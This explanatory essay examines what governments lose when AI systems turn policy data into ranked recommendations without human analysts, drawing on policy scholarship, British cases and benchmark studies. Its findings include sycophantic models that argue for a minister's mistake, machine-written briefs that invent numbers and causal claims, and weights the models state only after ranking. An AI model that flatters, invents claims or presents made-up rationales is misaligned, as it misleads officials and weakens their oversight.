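# AI policy recommendations without human analysts in between: what is lost and how to keep deliberation real

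## What analysts do between the data and the decision

Policy analysis turns evidence about a public problem into advice for whoever has to decide what to do about it. Permanent officials do most of it, together with political advisers, parliamentary researchers and consultants. In *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* (early 2025), the Institute for Government, a London think tank, traces the job in Britain back to the Northcote-Trevelyan Report of 1854, which called for permanent officers to "advise, assist, and, to some extent, influence" ministers. In Washington the profession grew quickly in the 1970s. *Policy Science as Metaphysical Madness* (2023), the web edition of a sceptical essay Banfield wrote around 1980, counts about 28,000 professionals on the staff of Congress, a growing share of them trained in policy research. Congress had also set up four analytic bodies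 since 1970, including the Congressional Budget Office.

These analysts and advisers form a human translation layer, which turns the results of analysis into options, caveats and advice for a decision-maker. AI systems can now do much of this work alone, going from raw data to a ranked recommendation, a list of possible actions ordered from best to worst or sorted into keep and cut. How much a government loses when AI replaces the human layer depends on what the layer was doing. Part of its work was summarising, which machines do well and fast, and part was deliberation, the weighing of reasons for and against several options before choosing.

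### From a spreadsheet to a minister's desk

Suppose a health minister asks in September how to cut hospital crowding this winter. The case and its numbers are invented. A ministry analyst opens a dataset with three winters of arrivals, waiting times, occupied beds and discharge dates for every hospital in the country.

The high occupancy figures in the spreadsheet show crowding but not its cause. Too many people may be arriving, or patients who are well enough to leave may have nowhere to go. *Siri Humphrey*, a 2019 workshop paper by Armstrong, Beretta and colleagues on whether a machine could replace the policy analyst, considers almost the same question and finds two questions in it, one about shifting staff and patients to meet surges in demand and one about the long-term causes of the waits. Majone (1980), in *The Craft of Applied Systems Analysis*, cites the earlier analyst E. S. Quade's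 view that the first task is usually to find out what the problem is, and that the answer changes as the work goes on. The analyst's first contribution is therefore to define the problem, and here she decides that it is mostly about discharge.

Next she draws up options, which might include extra ward beds, paid places in care homes, evening clinics with family doctors, an app that steers patients to quieter hospitals, and doing nothing new. An option belongs on the list only if somebody can carry it out. Armstrong and colleagues note, for instance, that a forecast of a surge is useful only to a hospital manager who is free to act on it. Much of this knowledge never reaches a database. According to the Institute for Government, a policy to make hospitals run better requires knowing which parts of the system people are gaming, and how doctors, nurses and administrators will respond to a change.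 If a hospital moves patients to a side ward just before a waiting-time target expires, its figures will make conditions look better than they are, and the analyst will probably learn this from a phone call.

Analysts then explain which assumptions the recommendation depends on. Extra beds help only if there are nurses to staff them. Suppose beds are the cheapest remedy if hospitals can hire 400 nurses by December, as the calculation assumes, but care-home places are cheaper if they can hire only 150. A competent analyst says so plainly near the top of the note, because the minister may know something about nurse recruitment that the analyst does not.

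The analyst also reports objections. The finance ministry expects the money to run out in March. Care homes refuse patients who still need physiotherapy. A rural hospital dislikes the steering app because its "quieter" neighbour is forty miles away. She has to tell the minister which of these complaints she thinks are correct and which are self-interested.

Finally, the analyst puts her name, or her director's, at the foot of the note, and on Monday the minister can ask her why she preferred care homes to beds. This is a small form of accountability, the duty to explain and justify a decision, and it probably makes her write a more careful note.

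Armstrong and colleagues cite a survey in which government analysts ranked five descriptions of their job: connector, entrepreneur, listener, synthesizer and technician. They identified most with the synthesizer, who condenses many sources into advice, and least with the technician, who works on raw data. This is awkward for the profession because synthesis is the work language models do fastest. The workshop group was reassured by the other roles and by the trust that grows between an adviser and a decision-maker, which they thought machines would not take over soon. They also held that briefing notes are a small part of what analysts do, but even if the notes take up few of an analyst's hours, they may be the part that reaches the minister.

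### Can analysis settle the choice?

People have long hoped that good enough analysis would make most of this work unnecessary. Hoppe (1999), in *Policy analysis, science and politics*, calls one version of this hope "analycentric". Its followers trusted techniques such as cost-benefit analysis and statistical decision theory, and thought the analyst's job was to make sure decisions followed the method. On this view, if the method is sound and the data are good, the top-ranked option is the right one, and a minister who picks another is making a mistake. The wider idea has public appeal. Pérez-Ortiz, in *Will AI replace policymakers?*, reports a 2020 survey of more than 2,500 people in 11 countries, in which 51% of Europeans favoured replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm.

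The policy scholar Giandomenico Majone gave the clearest test of when the hope is reasonable. *Policies as Theories* (Majone, 1980) argues that one can prove a decision correct only when three conditions hold at once. Observers must be able to separate the decision's effects from everything else that is going on, a well-tested theory must connect the means to the ends, and people must agree on the goals. If any condition fails, there is no objective test of correctness, and the decision can rest only on agreement, either on the policy itself or on the procedure for choosing it.

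The winter plan does badly on all three. A mild flu season would mean fewer patients on the wards whatever the minister did. Any estimate of how many beds one care-home place frees comes from other winters and other towns. The finance ministry, the nurses and the patients want different things. Majone's argument still allows ranking in some cases. He thought that some managers' choices, such as where to build a school or whether to expand a plant, come close to the textbook model, with well-defined options and fairly predictable results. He also wrote that how people decide hardly matters when they can check the outcome without dispute. Much of the disagreement about removing analysts is over how many public questions can be checked this way.

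Majone thought the analyst resembled a lawyer more than an engineer. Milan's *Producers of policy arguments* reproduces the passage from Majone's 1989 book, which says the analyst's basic skills are in argument, such as probing assumptions, weighing evidence and drawing on many different sources. It adds that any important advice contains value judgments, which need explaining and defending. On this view, the caveats and the replies to objections are a large part of the product, and a bare ranking leaves them out.

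Aaron Wildavsky, who helped to found the policy school at Berkeley, emphasised scepticism. His 1979 book, *Speaking Truth to Power*, is now in print as Wildavsky's *The Art and Craft of Policy Analysis* (2018). In the introduction to the reissue, Guy Peters explains that politics is full of enthusiasts, and that the analyst speaks truth to power by making them look at the costs and unintended effects of what they want. In the opening chapter, *Policy Analysis Is What Information Systems Are Not* (2018), Wildavsky argues that a difficulty becomes a problem only when someone can suggest a solution that a particular organisation could carry out. An information system may measure crowding to the minute, but somebody still has to work out what the ministry can do about it.

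In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the American political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes advisers by how they affect the range of choice. An "issue advocate" tries to narrow the options, often to one, while an "honest broker" tries to clarify or widen them. In his restaurant analogy, reported in *American Scientist*, the advocate sends an out-of-town visitor to a favourite restaurant, and the broker provides information on all the restaurants in town. Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which an expert hides a preference by presenting it as pure science.

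By those definitions, a ranked recommendation with one clear winner is closer to advocacy than to brokerage, and closer to stealth advocacy if nobody can see who decided what counts. But Pielke's usual example of an honest broker is a website, Expedia, which shows customers their travel options and leaves the choice to them. Travel sites also sort their results, so software can widen or narrow a choice depending on which options it shows and in what order.

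These accounts, written by people who taught policy advice, describe what it should be, and they have their critics. Hoppe sympathises with the turn from proof to argument but concedes that debate sometimes fails to settle a question, and that someone with legitimate power then has to decide. He also notes that the more interpretive styles of analysis have few written rules, which makes their errors hard to catch. Human advisers, too, often fall well short of the ideal. Even so, the accounts identify five jobs: defining the problem, choosing the options, stating the assumptions, reporting the objections and answering for the advice. A machine may do some of these jobs, or they may go undone.

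### Three ways to thin the layer

Armstrong and colleagues imagined a health minister asking a machine how to improve emergency waits, and named the machine after Sir Humphrey, the senior official in the television comedy *Yes Minister*. By early 2025 the Institute for Government was treating something like this as ordinary. Redbox, a tool that the British government built to summarise the notes officials send to ministers, had more than 1,000 users in two departments, and a minister new to a subject could question a language model while officials were still writing their briefing. The institute sees a benefit in this, because a better-informed minister can push back harder. It also foresees ministers who grow attached to shallow talking points, and private offices (the small teams that manage what reaches a minister's desk) that lose control of what the minister reads first.

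Radin recalls in *The Evolution of the Policy Analysis Field* that the field's founders pictured advice as a conversation between two people. A minister who consults a chatbot still has a conversation, and the chatbot will list options and their drawbacks on request. But if the question is about hospitals, for example, nobody has called them, nobody in the finance ministry has read the answer before the minister does, and nobody has signed it. Whether the minister encounters a serious objection may depend on how they word the question.

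**A pipeline scores the options.** Software predicts what each option would do, multiplies each predicted effect by a weight (a number for how much one goal counts against the others), adds up the results and sorts the options by total. Whoever built the system made the analyst's choices by defining the problem, listing the options and setting the weights, perhaps a year before the minister asked and perhaps without noticing that these choices were political. Pérez-Ortiz illustrates the underlying difficulty by inviting readers to try writing a function that captures human values.

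The British government has built at least one tool that stops short of this. It searches the statute book for duties to report or consult. *Government Departments* (Hermer, 2026), a written answer from the attorney general, states that the tool does not indicate whether a duty is useful or unnecessary. If it also scored each duty's usefulness, the same search would produce a list of duties to keep and duties to cut.

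When officials stay but only approve what a language model drafts, the process looks the same from outside, because the same people send the same kind of note under the same names. The Institute for Government describes how the substance of their work can still be lost. Evidence rarely points one way, and senior officials and ministers normally question the author of a note about how she reached her view, which brings out the trade-offs. If a model wrote the first draft, it may have ranked some political principles above others without this being obvious in the text. An official who does not look for that ranking will pass it on to a minister who may not share it, and will have little to say when questioned.

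The design that Armstrong and colleagues sketched in 2019 contains a mild version of the same drift. A model drafts several briefing notes, and a human analyst picks one and corrects it. The system stores the corrections so that later drafts come closer to what the minister wants. This improves the drafts, as the group intended, but it also leaves the analyst less to correct each time, and an analyst who finds nothing to correct for months may stop checking.

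The institute also worries about skill. Junior officials learn a subject by gathering and summarising evidence, which is the work that the models take over, while the official's remaining value lies in knowing enough to check the models' output. The institute suggests reserving some basic tasks for juniors at first, and running trials of apprenticeships or frontline postings. It still considers the benefits of the technology too large to ignore, and expects officials to use the time they save to find out things that nobody has written down. Some of the technical limits it listed are now out of date, such as models knowing nothing after their training date, but its point about hidden priorities still holds because they are harder to spot in a more fluent draft.

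British ministers describe milder uses than these. Richards (2026), in *Ministry of Justice*, told parliament in April that staff there use AI in policy work to brainstorm, clarify drafts and search public information. For legislation, Thomas-Symonds (2026), in *Cabinet Office*, said that officials mostly use it to check and critique drafts, which if anything adds a check. But these descriptions don't show whether the layer of human analysis has thinned, because they fit both an official who tests a draft hard and one who approves it without scrutiny. The pressure is towards more use. Britain's AI minister ordered changes in October 2026 to guidance that had urged civil servants to limit their use of AI, according to Koopman (2026), in *AI minister updates guidance after 'don't thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*.

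### One claim or a whole programme

Most of the evidence on how officials work with machine advice comes from case decisions, which concern one person, firm or grant, such as a decision on a benefit claim. The winter plan is general policy, meaning a rule, budget or programme that applies to many people at once. One department can make both kinds of decision. Armstrong and colleagues mention that Canada's immigration ministry brought in AI to help with a backlog of claims. Whether one refugee's application has merit is a case decision, while how many refugees Canada should admit next year is general policy.

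Repetition makes the biggest difference. Majone observes that the operations researchers of the Second World War could test theories built on earlier military operations against later ones, because the operations recurred. Benefit claims also recur, thousands of times a month under the same law, so researchers can count how often a system or an official gets them wrong. A winter plan happens only once. It also has more parts. *From Evidence-Based Policy Making* describes a policy as a set of connected actions aimed at several connected goals over a period of time. The law usually sets a caseworker's goal, whereas people often argue about what the goal of a general policy should be.

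Findings about how caseworkers read recommendations should therefore apply fairly well to ministers and their officials. They too are likely to show automation bias, the habit of following a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. This is an inference, and ministers could be less prone to the bias than caseworkers because they have more advisers and more time, or more prone because they are less likely ever to learn that the advice was bad. Accuracy rates hardly carry over at all, because they presuppose an agreed right answer.

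Evidence about appeals is the weakest guide. A claimant who loses a benefit knows it and can challenge the decision, and these challenges leave a record of errors. But if a ministry buys beds when it should have bought care-home places, a patient who waits nine hours in a corridor as a result has no decision to appeal, and probably nobody will ever trace her wait to a number in a scoring formula.

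## How human and machine policy advice compare

In the invented winter plan, a careful analyst told the minister which assumption mattered most. Much real policy gets less care than that. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, recalls watching "four blokes from the same school" settle a policy overnight in Downing Street, with pizza and a beer or two, so that the government could announce it in the morning. She used to run the data science team there and saw this happen more than once. Replacing that meeting with a language model would have lost very little deliberation, because the meeting involved hardly any. An assessment of what is lost when human analysts do less therefore has to start from the advice ministers actually get.

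### The advice ministers get now

Gilbert accepts that a department at its best spends months researching a policy, costing it and consulting people who know the field. At other times a minister or political adviser arrives with a firm view, and if that view is based on a mistake, nobody present may have the seniority or any reason to point it out. She also describes policymakers who protect themselves by choosing measures whose effects are so distant or diluted that no one can tell whether they worked.

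Her main example is Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion reform of probation, the service that supervises offenders outside prison. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice split the service in England and Wales in two and gave low- and medium-risk cases to 21 private companies, whose pay depended partly on results. The ministry moved fast, ran no pilot and overrode the objections of probation staff. Reoffending figures take two years to arrive, and nobody can attribute them to a particular company, so the ministry was paying for a result it could not properly measure. By the time Parliament's Public Accounts Committee warned in 2016 that the payment model could not work, the contracts were already running.

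The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but those who did committed 22% more offences each, which more than offset the fall. Recalls to prison of people on short sentences surged. A chief inspector called the system irredeemably flawed, and ending the contracts early cost taxpayers another £467 million.

This case is damning, but it isn't obviously evidence against human advisers. The people who ran probation objected beforehand, and the ministry went ahead anyway. A language model would probably have spotted the measurement problem too, but the ministry could have ignored its warning even more easily, since a model cannot resign or take its objection to a parliamentary committee. The £10.4 billion forecast was the department's own analysis, though, which reflects poorly on the ministry's analysts.

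Gilbert's second example makes a stronger case for machine advice. In March 2022 staff at a new prison, Five Wells, told the justice secretary that they called prisoners "residents" to help with rehabilitation. In April the ministry told prison staff across England and Wales to stop, saying that soft language had damaged public confidence. Gilbert could find no polling on whether the public cared. She presumes that the decision-makers had not read the 60 years of research on how labels affect offenders. That research doesn't settle the matter, and she found no clean study of the word "resident" itself. But there is decent evidence that negative labels make other people expect reoffending. A model could have given the minister all of this information, including the caveats, in minutes.

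Delay is easier to measure. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Definitions, digital and distance* quotes an estimate that 25 analysts need about three months to analyse 30,000 consultation responses. That is roughly 20 responses per analyst per working day, and the minister may decide before the team finishes. The foundation, a British social policy charity, also complains of the distance between the people who write policy and those who deliver it, and between officials and any evidence of what their last policy did.

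Insiders tend to blame the system more than the staff. In *Civil Service Reform*, Sainsbury (2025) remembers the officials he worked with as a minister as enthusiastic and hardworking people in a dysfunctional organisation. The Institute for Government's *How to improve the ministerial submissions system* calls the process by which officials send ministers written advice "outdated and dysfunctional". The Institute has also traced decades of failure on problems such as underfunded social care, and it wants officials to answer more directly for their advice.

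There is less evidence that advisers shade their advice to please the people they advise, and most of it is testimony like Gilbert's. The conditions for it certainly exist. *The ministerial-civil service relations reset hasn’t gone to plan* (Bryer, 2026) says relations between British ministers and officials have deteriorated since 2024, and describes how the prime minister accused too many officials of wallowing in a "tepid bath of decline" and the government sacked the head of the Foreign Office. Officials who saw this may well be careful about what they put in writing, but that is a guess about their motives, not a measure of how often they soften their advice.

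There is a serious case for using fewer human analysts. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) notes that language models can search more text than a team could read, and that officials can use them to check their own interpretations for bias. A model has no promotion to lose. It is also available late at night, when a small group may be making the decision, and asking it for the ten best objections takes almost no effort. Some supporters add that relying on fewer analysts would make government easier to scrutinise.

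The case for machine policy advice is strongest where no analyst would otherwise be consulted. Much of the bad policy in these accounts came from powerful people who bypassed or overruled their advisers, and a machine that raises objections at that point can help, provided someone asks it to. But language models tend to agree with the person asking, so a minister who is confidently wrong may get a well-written argument for the same mistake. Removing analysts a department already has would require evidence that machine advice is at least as good as theirs.

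### Tests of written advice

Safaei and Longo (2024), in *The End of the Policy Analyst?*, ran the most direct comparison. They compared briefing notes written by software, by people, and by software with a person editing the draft. Two panels of retired senior public servants judged the notes against a rubric. The researchers told only one panel that software was involved, to see whether knowing this changed the judgments. They concluded that the software could not produce useful briefings on its own, although the panels' comments suggested that its notes might supplement an analyst's work.

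Safaei and Longo's result is now mostly out of date as an assessment of machines. Their article came out in March 2024, the tools it tested are older still, and they expected quick improvement, especially if models got access to past briefings. The Australian National University's *AI has policymaking potential, but it can't brief a minister* describes an exercise from the same period, in which students had ChatGPT write a ministerial brief soon after its launch. The design of Safaei and Longo's briefing-note experiment remains more useful than its result because the judges had long careers in government, they compared human and machine notes, and one panel did not know that any machine was involved. Two larger tests of written advice have since appeared, but each lacks part of this design.

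Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, built PubRec-Bench from 110 inspection reports and case reviews on care homes, foster care and serious harm to children in Britain and the United States. Two people went through each report and picked out passages of evidence that clearly led to a recommendation, which gave 493 recommendations. The researchers showed only the evidence to three models, GPT-4o, Cohere's Command R+ and the small Llama 3 8B, and asked each model to write a recommendation. GPT-4o did slightly better on automatic scoring, so experts with policymaking experience rated its work on a random sample of 240 recommendations.

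With no worked example in the prompt, GPT-4o's recommendations averaged between 2.89 and 2.97 for coherence on a scale from 1 to 3, depending on the set of reports, and between 2.79 and 2.86 for relevance to the evidence. They averaged only about 2.5 for agreement with the human-written recommendations. Edwards and colleagues think the lower score may mean that the model offers a different perspective, but it could equally mean that the model missed what the reviewers thought most important.

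The experts also judged around 60% of the machine's recommendations "actionable", meaning that an agency could put them into practice. This figure is hard to interpret because the experts saw the human recommendations only as a reference and did not rate them in the same way. The human share could be well above 60% or below it. Edwards and colleagues say that the usual process often produces poor recommendations, and one human recommendation in their data is for a "7 minute briefing" and some top tips on acting on gut feelings.

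The model also had help from people, who had already found the relevant paragraphs in reports averaging about 8,000 to 13,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They had therefore done most of the work of defining the problem. The researchers tried two prompts, and the one that scored better overall told the model, "Please do not include context or rationale at this stage". The test therefore measured how well a model writes recommendations without giving reasons and, according to Majone, reasons are much of what an adviser provides.

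In *Sci2Pol*, Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a different job, turning a scientific paper into a short brief for policymakers. They collected 85 papers whose authors had also published a policy brief, mostly in journals such as *Nature Energy*, and built 18 tasks around them. The tasks range from reordering shuffled sentences to writing a whole brief and checking claims against the evidence. Of 13 models, Grok-3-beta came first with an average of 77 out of 100. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75, GPT-4o came fifth with 72, and Llama 3.1 8B came last with 57.

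Eight of the 13 models scored lower for writing briefs and their sections than for checking facts, though the two scores are not strictly comparable because another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the writing. Grok-3-beta scored highest for writing, with 87. No model averaged above 86% at deciding whether evidence supported a claim, a task with definite right answers, so even the best got about one in seven wrong. Wu and colleagues also report that machine-written briefs commonly leave out central findings, invent numbers or causal claims, use overly technical language and make vague recommendations. An invented causal claim is the worst of these faults for a minister, who will not have read the paper.

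The same work shows how an average can mislead. The researchers trained Google's Gemma 27B on 639 further examples filtered from a collection of 5.6 million policy documents. Its overall score rose from 71.4 to 73.4, enough to pass GPT-4o. But the gain came from summarising, which rose from 75 to 86, while its score for writing briefs fell from 85 to 82. Another weakness is that scientists wrote the reference answers, and Wu and colleagues say that most scientists lack policy expertise.

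Every model in these two tests dates from 2025 or earlier. Current models are much more capable, so they would very probably score higher on both tests and would probably invent numbers less often. Higher scores would still be weak evidence of good judgment. *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) suggests why. It compares recommendations by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 with those of human researchers, using ten papers on Chinese social security. The study found DeepSeek-R1 more innovative than the humans, with proposals that coordinated several departments, set numerical targets and moved in phases. These features make a plan look thorough, but several departments have to agree before anything happens, and the study warns of solutions that are sound in theory but have no basis in real institutions.

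Policymakers seem to want a mix of AI and expert work. Burlacu, in *GenAI*, offered 813 Italian policymakers a series of choices among evidence summaries that differed in price, delivery time and who had made them. At a given price and speed, they preferred AI work with expert review to work by experts alone. They strongly disliked fully automated summaries, even when these saved money and time, though they were more accepting of AI when told that the model had passed validation for the task. Their preference matches what Safaei and Longo's panels suggested, but it doesn't show that AI work with expert review is more accurate.

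### Can models foresee what a policy will do?

An adviser who compares options has to predict their effects. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested whether language models can do this, using PolicyCast, a dataset of 1,260 policies about AI and 711 published expert analyses. They give a model material from before a decision and ask whether the policy will pass, which groups it will affect, and whether each will gain or lose.

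To test predictions of whether bills would pass, the researchers used 99 bills, of which 38 passed and 61 failed. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills that a method predicts correctly, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Basis of the prediction | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Only whether the bill is a US federal one | 0.86 |
| The text of the bill | 0.80 |
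| The text plus earlier events | 0.89 |
| Several model agents combined | 0.96 |

The one-line rule does well because Congress enacts so few bills. Le and colleagues found 558 bills with AI in their titles over six Congresses, of which 14 became law. A model that read the whole bill did worse than the rule, and adding information about earlier events raised it just above the rule. The 0.96 score is weak evidence of predictive skill, because the models behind it finished training after 64% of the bills and may have already learned their outcomes.

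Models were better at predicting whether a policy would help or harm a group than at identifying which groups it would affect. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on earlier cases and tested it on 12 broad groups, such as AI developers. It scored 0.85 out of 1 for predicting whether an affected group would benefit or suffer, at least 0.17 above two much larger models without this training, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3. It scored 0.62 for identifying the affected groups, on a measure that penalises both missed groups and false alarms. Missing a group is a serious fault in policy advice because nobody will have asked for that group's objections.

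The models in the study are also old, with GPT-3.5 dating from 2023 and the others from 2024. Newer models would not fix the more basic problem that the answers counted as right are themselves opinions. They come from researchers' coding of past cases and from labels that software extracted from published texts, and when two people labelled the same 90 cases they agreed on 72%. A high score means that a model agrees with analysts about who will gain, whether or not those people actually gained. Human forecasters did not attempt the same 99 bills, so PolicyCast cannot show whether an experienced parliamentary clerk would do better than the models.

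Le and colleagues also tried something that looks much more like deliberation, having models play the interested parties and argue with one another. This did not reliably improve the forecasts, and a single prompt covering all the parties did better than separate agents. In three simulated ten-round negotiations over the 2022 American semiconductor export controls, no party changed its stated position, even where the written summaries described a shift.

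Researchers replayed 121 cases in which one AI agent had accepted another's proposal. The agent took the proposed action in 5.8% of cases when it received no proposal, 35.5% when it received the full persuasive pitch, and 40.5% when the prompt only named the action as an available option. These figures suggest that the agent was responding to the option being available, and that the arguments had no effect. A government that commissions a simulated debate should therefore not treat the transcript as evidence that the agents weighed the arguments.

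### Good text and good outcomes

None of these tests measures the results of a recommendation. Transforming Rehabilitation would probably have scored well on the PubRec-Bench criteria. It was coherent, relevant to a real problem, and actionable, since the ministry carried it out. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) describes something similar on a smaller scale. The tests also grade a document, whereas Armstrong and colleagues considered the exchange between adviser and decision-maker essential to the work.

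Researchers have good reasons to grade the text. The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From Laboratories to Language Models* points out that a scientist's readers can check whether an experiment followed a clear procedure, which is often easier than running the experiment. Policy analysis has few such checks. An analyst can improve an assessment by spending tens or hundreds of hours on objections, but a busy decision-maker may be unable to tell it from a careless one. Fluent machine drafts probably make this worse, because good prose used to be at least a weak sign that someone had taken care.

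This difficulty also affects how far one can extrapolate from recent progress in AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They agree that progress on easily verified tasks has been rapid, but when they had frontier AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

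Their evidence concerns AI research, so applying it to policy advice is an inference, though a reasonable one. An official can check whether a quoted figure appears in the source, and can find out within a year or two whether a bill passed. But the question of what to do about crowded hospitals is open-ended in their sense, and it fails Majone's conditions for proving a decision correct. Machines are likely to overtake analysts first on the checkable parts of the job, and they overtook them in reading speed long ago. Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who treat existing professions as fixed points that technology must fit around, and they want serious reform of institutions. Human advice is also hard to verify, and nobody has shown that analysts' notes lead to better hospitals.

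*AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) reports an experiment in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle at Cambridge used models in four ways to process 63 United Nations documents. They found no technical criterion for choosing between the four, which trade speed and cost against depth and oversight. The choice can matter a good deal, and in case decisions *Street-Level AI* (2025) found that models were markedly inconsistent in how they ranked homeless people for help. If a department says only that it replaced its analysts with AI, outsiders still lack most of the information they need.

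A randomised trial in government would be better evidence than any benchmark. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva, 2026) is a registered trial in Sri Lanka. The researchers plan to recruit about 60 middle-ranking and senior officials who draft or review policy documents, and to give a random half of them access to an AI platform. The platform searches Sri Lankan policy papers and evaluations by international development organisations, summarises what it finds, and links each main finding to its source. Officials are due to use it from September 2026 to September 2027, and the trial is due to end in January 2028. The registry entry, last updated in June 2026, lists the trial as "in development".

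The main outcomes are officials' attitudes to evidence and AI tools, measured by a 28-item questionnaire, and their use of evidence, measured by a single survey question. As a secondary outcome, the researchers will read the policy documents to see how much research they use. With 30 people in each group, the trial can reliably detect only a large effect, of at least 0.73 standard deviations. An effect that size would put the average official with the platform ahead of about three-quarters of those without it. The trial could easily miss a smaller but useful improvement. A clear success would show that officials value or use evidence more, but the trial doesn't measure whether Sri Lanka's economic policies improve as a result.

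## How data become a ranking and which choices go unseen

A ranked recommendation is a list of options with a score beside each. To produce it, somebody chooses the problem and the data and lists the options. Software then predicts each option's effects, puts them on a common scale, weights them, adds them up and sorts the options by total score. Every step except the sorting involves judgment. Even adding is a choice, because it lets a high score for benefit make up for a terrible score for fairness.

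In the invented winter plan, the ministry might define the problem as long waits in emergency departments, since hospitals record those to the minute. The analysis then leaves out patients who stay at home because they expect a long wait, and an option that would help them scores no higher for doing so. The ranking also can't include an option that nobody listed. The model has to learn from earlier winters, so somebody decides which winters count as normal and what to do about missing records. Shortcuts at this stage can do a lot of harm, as when Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's yearly income across fortnights to work out what they owed. Finally, hours of waiting, pounds and fairness between regions have no common unit, so whoever puts them on one scale is deciding, perhaps without realising it, how many hours are worth a million pounds.

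### Small changes in the weights

For three goals, the usual formula is:

S = w1·v1 + w2·v2 + w3·v3

S is an option's total. Each v is its score for one goal, from 0 to 1, and each w is that goal's weight. The weights add up to 1. Suppose the ministry has narrowed its list to care-home places, extra ward beds and evening clinics, and scores them for benefit, low cost and fairness, with starting weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

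| Option | Benefit | Low cost | Fairness | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: care-home places | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| B: ward beds | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| C: evening clinics | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Care-home places come first with a score of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.62. If an official moves 0.1 of weight from benefit to fairness, the order reverses completely. Nothing about the hospitals has changed, and either set of weights is easy to defend.

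A shift of much less than 0.1 can change the winner. If t is the weight moved from benefit to fairness, A's total is 0.62 − 0.5t, B's is 0.61 − 0.1t and C's is 0.58 + 0.4t. A and B tie at t = 0.025, and B and C tie at t = 0.06. These are tipping points, the values of an assumption at which the top-ranked option changes. Care-home places win if benefit has a weight of 0.48, and ward beds win if it has a weight of 0.47. No minister's views about hospital waits are precise enough to distinguish between those weights. Looking for tipping points is one form of sensitivity analysis, which means rerunning an analysis with different assumptions to see whether the answer changes. Software can display the results beside the ranking.

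A small change in a prediction can also change the ranking. With the original weights, care-home places lose their lead if their benefit score is 0.88 instead of 0.90, a tiny difference for a forecast based on other winters and other towns.

The choice of scale is harder to notice. Suppose the care-home places cost £70 million, the clinics £50 million and the beds £30 million, and the software scores costs on a scale from free to the most expensive option on the list. The list used for the table also included a temporary hospital at £100 million, which nobody wanted and which came last. If an official deletes it, the care-home places become the most expensive option and their score for low cost falls from 0.3 to 0, while the beds now score 0.57 and the clinics 0.29. With the original weights, the totals become 0.53 for care-home places, 0.57 for beds and 0.52 for clinics, so removing an option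 that had no chance makes the beds win.

Many rankings depend less on the weights than this one does. If care-home places had scored highest on all three goals, they would have ranked first under any weights. But a minister who sees only the order cannot tell whether different weights would change it.

### Rankings without stated weights

A language model can rank the same options without stating any weights. A minister describes the problem, and the model lists the options with a sentence or two of reasons for each. The order still implies a trade-off. If the model used the scores in the table and gave cost a weight of 0.3, it must have given benefit a weight above 0.475 to put care-home places first. The list doesn't show whether that weight was 0.48 or 0.7, or whether the model applied consistent weights. *Street-Level AI* found marked inconsistency when models ranked homeless people for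 help, which suggests that models sometimes don't weigh options consistently.

Asking the model for its weights is of limited use. It will supply plausible numbers, but it writes them after the ranking, which may not have been based on them. It works better to ask for the scores first, have an official set the weights, and calculate the totals in a spreadsheet. The scores still come from the model, but anyone can check the weights and the arithmetic. An official can also estimate the weights implied by the model's own ranking by changing one option a little at a time (making the care-home places £5 million more expensive, for example) and seeing when the order changes, much as economists infer what people value from what they buy.

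Human analysts often can't say how much weight they give each criterion either. But a minister can at least ask an analyst whether she would still prefer care homes if fairness mattered more, and remember the answer next time. Some critics call it "values laundering" to present a political choice of this kind as a technical result.

### One measure or eleven

A research system from 2026 shows how far the weights can move a recommendation when somebody does state them. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, looked for the best set of measures against three harms that generative AI might cause through the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Their formula has the same shape as the one above:

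F = α·M − β·C + γ·D

M is the reduction in harm, C is cost and D is how much the public wants the measures. The weights are α, β and γ.

Members of the public had suggested the measures, including 31 against political manipulation alone, such as better teaching of digital literacy in schools. To estimate M, the researchers started from short stories about each harm, set in the United States about five years ahead. Language models rewrote the stories as if a given set of measures were in force, and OpenAI's o3-mini rated how severe and how widespread the harm was before and after. The four researchers rated the costs themselves. Crowdworkers had rated how far they agreed with each measure and how urgent it was. Since 31 measures allow more than two billion combinations, the team searched them with a genetic algorithm, which keeps recombining the best sets found so far.

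They ran the search under seven sets of weights and averaged the results over the three harms.

| Weight on harm reduction | Weight on cost | Weight on public preference | Average number of measures chosen | Average fall in rated severity (5-point scale) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 7 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 1.67 |
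| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.42 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.19 |
| 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.28 |

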